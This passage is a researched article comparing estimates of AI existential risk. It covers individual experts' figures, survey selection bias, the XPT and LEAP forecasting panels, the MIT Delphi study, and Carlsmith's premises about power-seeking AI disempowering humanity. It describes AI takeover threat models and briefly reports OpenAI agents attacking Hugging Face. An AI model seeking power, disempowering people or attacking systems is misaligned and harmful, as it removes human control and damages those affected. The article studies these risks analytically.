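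The BBC then asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, about a 10% chance within a decade. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" and that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Hinton was responding to an existing figure, so his 10% and Hubinger's aren't independent estimates. However, Srugim's *אבי הבינה המלאכותית" מזהיר* reports that he had earlier given a range of about 10% to 20%.

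Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a probability from someone with Hubinger's job title sounds like an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Many readers will take the figure that way. But a warning without a number is no better founded, and it is harder to dispute. When Chivers quoted Paul Christiano on the "meaningful risk" of losing control, readers couldn't tell whether Christiano meant 2% or 50%.

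Christiano was more specific in lectures that autumn. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems control Earth as humans do now, and people are as powerless to stop them as a private citizen facing the US military. He thought the chance of this would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower because he expected some restraint, and he said that any number was a subjective opinion. His figure is unusual because it is for disempowerment. He thinks many people would probably die in a takeover, but he considers the loss of self-determination a disaster even if they don't.

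Also in September, the nonprofit Palisade Research began publishing video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

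Palisade says its interviewees aren't a representative sample. SMARTmania reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts, that the people who agreed were mostly those with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews, and only one of the 12 was with somebody who had worked at Anthropic. The series therefore can't test Coxon's claim that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone, though it does show that some well-placed researchers will say so on camera under their own names.

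Nearly everyone who knows AI risk well has some stake in the subject. The Los Angeles Times describes some cynics' theory that big AI companies advertise the dangers to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told Palisade's viewers that they should certainly distrust her because the lab pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. The cynics' theory fits Irving poorly, since he has left the labs and says they should simply slow down. But he now works at an AI nonprofit he co-founded, and nonprofits that work on AI risk depend on donors who take the risk seriously.

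Some researchers in the same debates give very low estimates. Nora Belrose, one of the 17 interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety*, gave an AI takeover about a 1% chance. She was more worried about extreme and permanent inequality, which she put at around 5%. Yann LeCun's estimate is less than 0.01%, according to widely shared lists of such figures.

### Why the figures can't be averaged

| Person | Outcome | Time limit | Condition | Figure |
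|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | A decade | None | More than 10% |
| Nanda, 2026 | Human extinction | None reported | None reported | At least 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Human extinction | None reported | None reported | About 50% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | None for this figure | Fastest and easiest development | About 50% |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | AI kills everyone | None | None | About 20% |
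| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Some sort of catastrophe | None | None | About 70% |
| Belrose, 2024 | AI takeover | None | None | About 1% |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on forecasting at OpenAI, gave both of his figures in one answer in Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024). A list might include either figure, but their average, 45%, isn't his probability for any outcome.

The two 50% estimates in the table are also for different things. Irving's is for extinction and, as reported, is unconditional. Christiano's is for takeover if companies rush to build AI. Someone who accepted Christiano's 50%, but put the chance of such a rush at one in three and the risk of takeover otherwise at 10%, would have an overall estimate of about 23%.

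An AI takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction. In a discussion of the Summit results, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying these figures gives a roughly 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction. A list of estimates could therefore cite Shlegeris at 35% or 9%, depending on which outcome it covers.

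"More than 10%" and "at least 10%" are lower limits, so recording them as 10% is a guess. Lists of estimates also leave out people who refuse to give a number, including some of the most confident people on both sides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a book about superhuman AI with Nate Soares titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects polite percentages, according to International Business Times. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. He doubts that today's methods can produce new concepts or improve themselves without human help, but he gives no probability.

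Even if everyone had answered the same question, the average would depend on who was on the list. Without any new evidence about AI, it would rise if ten more of Palisade's contacts were added and fall if ten of LeCun's were.

### Whether fear or study comes first

The surveys have a milder form of the same problem. People often choose to work on AI risk because they already think it is high, so it isn't surprising when surveys find that they do. *Big Picture AI Safety* makes this point about its own interviewees, all of whom at least partly accepted that AI is an existential risk. The usual reply is that specialists have studied the question more than anyone else and are worried because of what they learned.

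Even if people who work on AI risk are real experts, a survey of them will misrepresent what careful study leads people to think if worried people are more likely to enter the field. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments with equal care, and 200 of them put the risk at 25% while 800 put it at 1%. If 20% of the more worried group and 1% of the others take jobs in the field, it gains 40 people from the first group and 8 from the second. In a survey of these 48 specialists, the median estimate would be 25% and the mean 21%. Among all 1,000 people, the median would be 1% and the mean 5.8%.

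The objection has limits, because someone who gives human extinction a 2% chance already has ample reason to work on preventing it. At least one of Bensinger's respondents was in that position. Fear of the outcome can explain why so few specialists answer 0.01%, but it doesn't easily explain why some answer 10% and others 80%, since either figure would be reason enough to join the field. Long study doesn't seem to bring specialists to the same answer either. The staff of MIRI and OpenAI knew many of the same arguments, but their median answers were 70% and 26%.

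Nobody seems to have run the survey needed to settle which comes first. It would ask people for an estimate when they first encounter the arguments and again a few years later, including those who had lost interest and left.

Selection bias matters less for some uses of these surveys. They are good evidence that specialists disagree about both the size of the risk and how things would go wrong, because a group chosen partly for its agreement would, if anything, disagree less than everyone who has studied the subject. The surveys also contradict the idea that people who work on AI risk mostly expect the worst. At least half of the Summit's respondents gave humanity a 75% or higher chance of surviving to 2100 and still controlling its future.

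The Summit median of 25% is also more useful as a rough ceiling than as an estimate. If worried people are more likely to join the field and to be invited, the median among everyone who has studied the question closely is probably lower. These surveys can't show how much lower, because they didn't reach the people who looked at the arguments, weren't persuaded and went to work on something else.

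## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

In a forecasting tournament, specialists and outsiders answer the same questions and then argue about their answers, so a tournament can include some of the sceptics whom surveys of specialists miss. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 and has since set up a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The 2025 MIT Delphi study also let its experts exchange reasons and revise their ratings over three rounds.

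Forecasting tournaments and expert panels require far more effort from participants than a questionnaire does. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI took a median of 16 minutes to complete the whole survey. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), one XPT participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single pandemic question. Participants also write down their reasons, which helps readers distinguish a considered forecast from one based on a misread question, and they can revise their answers after hearing objections. Organisers can check forecasts of near-term events against what happens.

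Superforecasters earned that name by accurately forecasting questions that resolve within about two years. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over eighty years, so none of this guarantees a good forecast for 2100.

### Who took part in the XPT

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research first identified superforecasters, and his colleagues recruited participants for the tournament in spring 2022. They promised in their call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, to team superforecasters with experts on AI, biological threats, climate and nuclear war. Two analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

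The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Hadshar's account of the AI results, written with the institute, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two totals are probably swapped. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

The tournament had the same selection problem as surveys of specialists. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also had less reason to spend months on a forecasting contest, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who signed up and stayed may have been unusually worried, or just unusually willing to take strange ideas seriously.

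Participants went through four stages. They first forecast on their own and wrote down their reasons, then joined teams, where they read and commented on each other's reasoning and could update their forecasts. Each team also summarised its members' main arguments on both sides. The organisers assigned each person at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can score

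For a question that resolves soon, rewarding accuracy is straightforward. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has probability q, but reports p, expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is smallest when p equals q, so people do best by reporting what they believe.

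If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be around to collect a prize, so a forecaster who cares only about money should put the chance of extinction at zero. Even if prizes could be paid in 2100, survival would hardly distinguish a good forecast from a bad one. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3% has a squared error of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% has one of about 0.00001. Someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally would then favour the lower one by only 50.7% to 49.3%. Before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) raised the broader problem that feedback on existential risk comes slowly and good short-range substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

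The XPT used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. Those whose predictions were closest to the others' actual forecasts scored best, so the organisers could calculate the scores as soon as the tournament ended. If the superforecasters' median were 0.4% and the experts' were 3%, someone who predicted 0.5% and 4% would beat someone who predicted 5% and 10%, whatever either of them believed.

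The hope is that people who can't coordinate their answers will have to think through the evidence to guess what other careful people will conclude. According to Hadshar, there is some evidence that people who guess others' answers well also forecast short-range events well, but it's unclear whether this holds for long-range events.

A weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it doesn't penalise mistakes everyone shares. A participant who notices a danger that the others have overlooked gains nothing by predicting that they will see it too. The organisers partly made up for this by awarding prizes for good written reasons, so a participant with an unusual insight could benefit by convincing others of it.

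The score also rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts, not for their own. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the results, says the extinction figures are mostly the honest impressions of people with good track records. That seems right, because the tournament paid people to think hard about the long-run questions but couldn't pay them directly for being right.

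Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters, the median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Among the best-scoring fifth of AI experts, the median was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that group had only five people.

The high scorers' lower estimates deserve only a little extra weight, because their scores may not reflect better judgment about the risk. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and in a contest where most participants gave low numbers, that habit would lower the most worried people's scores the most. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts. Superforecasters were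 also no better than experts at predicting what experts would say. Their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

### What the forecasters predicted

The XPT counted AI as causing extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years.

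| Outcome caused by AI | Group | Median by 2030 | Median by 2050 | Median by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe was between five and six times as high. The MIT team cites the XPT as finding "roughly a 3% chance" of extinction from AI, but that figure comes only from the AI experts.

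The median expert from any field put the chance of human extinction from all causes, including pandemics and nuclear war, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. These figures are sometimes cited as estimates for AI alone. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, made this mistake himself when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him for *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

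The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). These medians suggest they thought about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in fifty nuclear ones, though dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what individuals think.

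Forecasters who gave low figures argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. They also expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI away from critical systems. Others replied that an AI system could use many methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. They added that a system might make Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of using the planet's resources.

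The argument about remote survivors is a good reason to doubt extinction, but it gives little reason to doubt disempowerment. If AI systems confined a billion survivors to a reserve like the one Daniel Filan imagined, the outcome would not count as extinction in the XPT. It would count as a catastrophe only because of the deaths, and a takeover that killed few people would count as neither. Someone could agree with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction and still think permanent disempowerment fairly likely.

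After the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI, here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Their median was 1%. In the tournament, the same people's median for extinction caused by AI was 0.225%, and Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI more than quadrupled their estimate. However, in the wording Hadshar gives, the later question is about human extinction and doesn't name AI as the cause, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, and 6% was also their median for extinction from any cause. Most people probably still had AI in mind, but the wider question could explain much of the rise.

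The superforecasters took AI risk seriously despite their low estimates. When participants divided a hypothetical $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they allocated $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Someone who puts the chance of AI-caused extinction well below 1% could still think an extra dollar would do more good on AI if other risks already get more money.

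Unlike many survey respondents, the superforecasters were evidently willing to give very small probabilities, such as their 0.0001% (one in a million) for 2030. But Karger told Rodriguez that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found that both groups, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress.

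### LEAP's 2026 survey of major risks

In LEAP, AI experts, superforecasters and the public answer the same questions. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results.

The question on AI-related catastrophe defined a catastrophe as the XPT did, as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasters answered it for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

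| Source | Condition | Median by 2030 | Median by 2050 | Median by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | None | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who gave LEAP's two medians for 2100 would have an overall estimate between 2% and 10%, assuming that intermediate rates of progress carry intermediate risks. If they gave rapid progress a 25% chance and treated everything else as slow, their overall estimate would be 4%. That is a third of the XPT experts' 12%, even though AI advanced greatly between 2022 and 2026.

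The two projects recruited different people, so the difference between their results isn't good evidence that experts have become less worried. The XPT had only 30 experts, some of whom came from a movement that worries about AI. The year 2030 was also about eight years away during the XPT and only four during LEAP. Still, the LEAP figures suggest that not every reasonable panel of AI experts would arrive at the XPT's 12%.

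The median forecast for 2100 is a fifth as high in LEAP's slow future as in its fast one, even though the slow future is slow only up to 2030. AI could still overtake people in 2040 and have decades to cause a disaster. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, which would explain why the forecast is so much lower when progress is delayed. Some experts may also have taken slow progress before 2030 as a sign that progress would stay slow. The forecasters disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold, and some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first.

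The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, their median estimate was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of their own total to AI. With slow progress, AI's share fell to roughly 30%.

For the AI catastrophe question, the institute's summary gives only the experts' medians, with no spread and no figures for superforecasters or the public. It gives all three groups' answers for a far smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put this at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts here, the reverse of the XPT's results for extinction, so low estimates of extinction apparently don't come from a general belief that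 AI is harmless.

LEAP also asked about authoritarian government, which bears on the possibility that people use AI to disempower other people. China and Russia are the only authoritarian states among the ten largest economies. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by 2040. Hundreds of millions of people would lose their freedom, but the loss would have to be permanent and nearly worldwide to count as the disempowerment of humanity.

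Some of LEAP's questions will resolve within a few years and need very exact wording. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

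### The MIT Delphi study

The MIT study produced much higher percentages than either of these projects. Its experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. In the XPT, the median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35% among AI experts and 0.01% among superforecasters.

The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through invitations, referrals, professional networks and a self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through referrals, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The survey ran in three rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people finished all three. After each of the first two rounds, the researchers sent everyone charts of the group's ratings and the anonymous reasons behind them.

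For each risk, experts divided 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, as things are | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
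| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI pursuing goals that people didn't intend | About 17% | 9% |

Five risks stayed above 10% in the more careful future. Three are in the table, and the other two were environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment (counted as one risk).

The study's bar for catastrophe is more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. This is far below the XPT's bar, the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. These numbers are therefore not estimates of the chance that human control ends, though readers could easily mistake them for that.

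The researchers in the MIT study first set the financial threshold for a "catastrophe" at $10 billion, then raised it during testing because some risks already do more damage than that every year. Experts in LEAP thought that, with rapid AI progress, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI had a one-in-four chance of reaching $93 billion or more by 2031. Widespread online fraud could therefore come close to counting as a "catastrophe" in the MIT study while leaving humanity in full control of its future.

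At the other end, the category includes outcomes that would count as permanent disempowerment, such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* says this example may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The list of risks also includes the loss of human agency, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines this as something that could leave people "disempowered". But experts gave a single probability for everything above the threshold, so nobody can tell how much of the 18% for concentrated power reflects permanent tyranny rather than lesser damage. The five-year limit makes the figures even less suitable, since many people who fear losing control to AI expect it to happen after 2030.

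The researchers also warn against inferring a high combined probability from the 18 risks, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated and the categories overlap. For example, a plague designed with an AI system's help could count both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%.

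Selection may also have pushed the figures up. Except when choosing their top concerns, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people answered for each one. People who study a danger are often those who fear it most. The figures are also means, which a few very high answers can raise. The results are more useful for comparing risks, because these problems affect all the risks to some degree.

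### What the arguments changed

The XPT was above all an experiment in persuasion. Superforecasters and experts argued for four months, with money on offer for convincing others, but according to Karger and colleagues neither group materially changed the other's views. If each group had considered the other as reliable as itself, they might have converged on about 1%, the geometric mean of their 0.38% and 3% estimates.

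The format is probably partly to blame. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained in comments quoted by Astral Codex Ten that the debate was spread too thinly over the 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few decisive issues, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, and never getting to know their team of about a dozen mostly anonymous users. Many experts also dropped out, which left superforecasters with fewer people to argue with.

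McCluskey had one success, with a teammate who thought it a great mystery how AI could ever understand cause and effect. He pointed the teammate to existing work on the problem, which made it seem solvable, but he suspected that this person had other doubts they never got round to discussing. Many superforecasters also thought that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look more closely. Forecasters like these might have changed their minds with more time.

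More time on a single subject doesn't seem to be enough to make forecasters agree, though. In a 2023 follow-up about AI alone, 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question and still converged very little, Karger told Rodriguez. The institute also asked a few XPT forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their original estimates.

Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when a wrong forecast is unlikely to embarrass them. The most worried participants made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation but would also fit a sincere belief that the danger lies decades away. The explanation could apply equally to the sceptics, who faced no more risk of embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100 than the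 worried participants did.

The two groups mostly agreed on subjects with a long historical record, such as climate change and ordinary epidemics. They also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, even when the institute compared the people most and least worried about AI. This makes it hard to settle their dispute about 2100 by checking their forecasts up to 2030, because those forecasts will mostly be right or wrong together.

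The Delphi study instead aimed to separate real disagreement from disagreement caused by misunderstood definitions. The experts' written reasons exposed a problem with one question that would have gone unnoticed in a one-off survey that asked only for numbers. Experts who rated risks to the welfare of AI systems explained that they couldn't sensibly apply a scale designed for harm to humans. The researchers left those ratings out of their charts and warned readers not to take the low scores as a judgement that the issue is unimportant.

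After three rounds, the Delphi experts still disagreed about the worst outcomes. Their median ratings of expected harm were close together, but they gave very different probabilities of catastrophe, and they differed most on risks without historical precedent, such as AI pursuing unintended goals. The study was a weak test of persuasion because the researchers pre-filled each person's earlier answers to save time, which made keeping an answer easier than changing it. It also included no group comparable to the superforecasters, so it couldn't show whether the experts' reasons would have convinced people outside their field.

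## Estimates built up from the steps of an argument

In the XPT and the Delphi study, participants gave one probability per outcome, so it was hard to see which part of the argument they disagreed about. Another approach is to break the argument into steps and put a probability on each. Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, while working at the funder Open Philanthropy.

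### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that beat the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His argument is that all of the following will be true by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
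2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
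6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

After the first, each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The 65% in the fourth premise isn't the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, which comes to about 14% once the first three premises are included. Multiplying all six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5%. Stopping after the fifth premise gives 5.4%, which is Carlsmith's implied probability that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by this route by 2070.

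He was least sure about the third and fifth premises. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve this. On the fifth premise, he noted that a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and so far less severe than the end of human control.

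Carlsmith called his 5% estimate "highly-unstable". It varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and between about 1% and 40% when he tried low and high probabilities for the premises.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving a reason or new figures for the premises. The closest he came to an explanation is in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a review by Nate Soares of MIRI with Carlsmith's replies. Carlsmith said there that he had been thinking about revising the fifth premise, because trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment might go together more often than he had assumed. But if he changed only that premise, its probability would have to rise from 40% to about 78% to bring the total to 10%, so he may well have raised others too.

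### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review the draft. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects twelve of the reviews, and an economist declined to make another public. Four of the twelve reviewers are philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. In its review form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked for rough probabilities because even those are more informative than words like "plausible".

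| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Safe systems harder | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99% | 50% | – | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Under 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
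| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
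| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | Over 77% |

Most reviewers' totals match the product of their own figures. The exceptions are Kokotajlo, whose figures multiply to 44%, and Soares, whose off-the-cuff figures multiply to 69%. Soares based his total on a shorter version of the argument.

The totals range from one in five million to more than three in four. The median is just under 3% and the mean is about 17%, but they come from twelve people chosen by a funder, so neither figure is good evidence of what any wider group thinks. The philosophers' totals alone range from Thorstad's one in five million to Levinstein's 12%.

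The reviewers were also responding to a report that contained Carlsmith's own figures. Four gave his exact 80% for incentives, and Leopold Aschenbrenner repeated his figures for three premises in a row. They may have agreed with him, but they may also have anchored on his numbers.

Everyone whose total was above Carlsmith's 5% gave every premise at least a 50% chance. Of the seven whose totals were lower, all but Tarsney gave at least one premise 20% or less, though they chose different ones. Wallace doubted that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. Ben Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. Aschenbrenner expected people to correct failures fairly easily, with help from other AI systems. He also thought that even uncorrected systems might have values only subtly different from ours, or better ones.

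Thorstad and Kokotajlo almost agree on when APS systems will be feasible (75% and 77%), and both give 98% to the claim that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. They differ moderately on incentives, where Kokotajlo's figure is 4.5 times Thorstad's, and on a trillion dollars of damage, where it is three times Thorstad's. They differ far more on the difficulty of building safe systems, where Kokotajlo's figure is 750 times Thorstad's, and on damage growing into disempowerment, where it is 190 times Thorstad's. If Thorstad adopted Kokotajlo's figures for just these last two premises, his total would rise from one in five million to about 3%.

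Thorstad wanted a more positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he was sceptical that any disempowerment would be permanent. Kokotajlo expected APS systems around 2030 and thought society might get no useful warning first, or might fail to act on one. But Thorstad's total is extremely sensitive to his smallest figures. If his 0.1% meant "very unlikely" and he would have accepted 1% just as readily, the total should be ten times as high.

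Soares and Carlsmith discussed the dispute over warnings in more detail. Soares thinks few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a warning on that scale probably won't come. He also doubts it would help, because COVID-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and governments still haven't banned research on making viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island. He could imagine research bans, and even threats of war against countries that kept building such systems, if a rogue AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it.

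### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy later funded Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, to have 21 of them assign probabilities to the same premises. They first worked alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, where other superforecasters could add forecasts. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports median forecasts of 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40% for the premises, in order, after a final round of updates in May 2023.

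| Chance that everything up to this point happens by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 52% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 21% | 42% |
| Power-seeking systems do $1 trillion of damage | 14% | 10% |
| Humanity is permanently disempowered | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 5.1% | 0.2% |

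The superforecasters gave the first three premises combined about twice the probability Carlsmith did, and they nearly agreed with him about the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. But they thought only one such disaster in twenty would end in permanent disempowerment, a lower share than he did.

The XPT's low extinction estimates did not show whether superforecasters expected AI to take over but leave survivors. The 0.5% estimate here suggests that superforecasters also consider takeover by uncontrolled AI unlikely, at least by 2070.

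When the superforecasters estimated the probability that all six premises were true, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. This doesn't prove that any of them were inconsistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' individual products. For example, one forecaster might give two premises probabilities of 100% and 10%, a second might give 10% and 100%, and a third 10% and 10%. Their individual products are 10%, 10% and 1%, so the median product is 10%. But the median for each premise is also 10%, and multiplying those two medians gives 1%.

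In a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives about a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200 from AGI that arrives by 2070. That is compatible with 1% by 2070, but it is another reason not to quote the 0.2% as the superforecasters' view of the danger.

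Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' lower estimate. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about events so far in the future. He was especially unwilling to defer on the last premise, where they gave 40% and he gave 95%, because it is largely about ethics. That reason seems fair, but it doesn't apply to the tenfold gap between their estimates of the chance of disempowerment.

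### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

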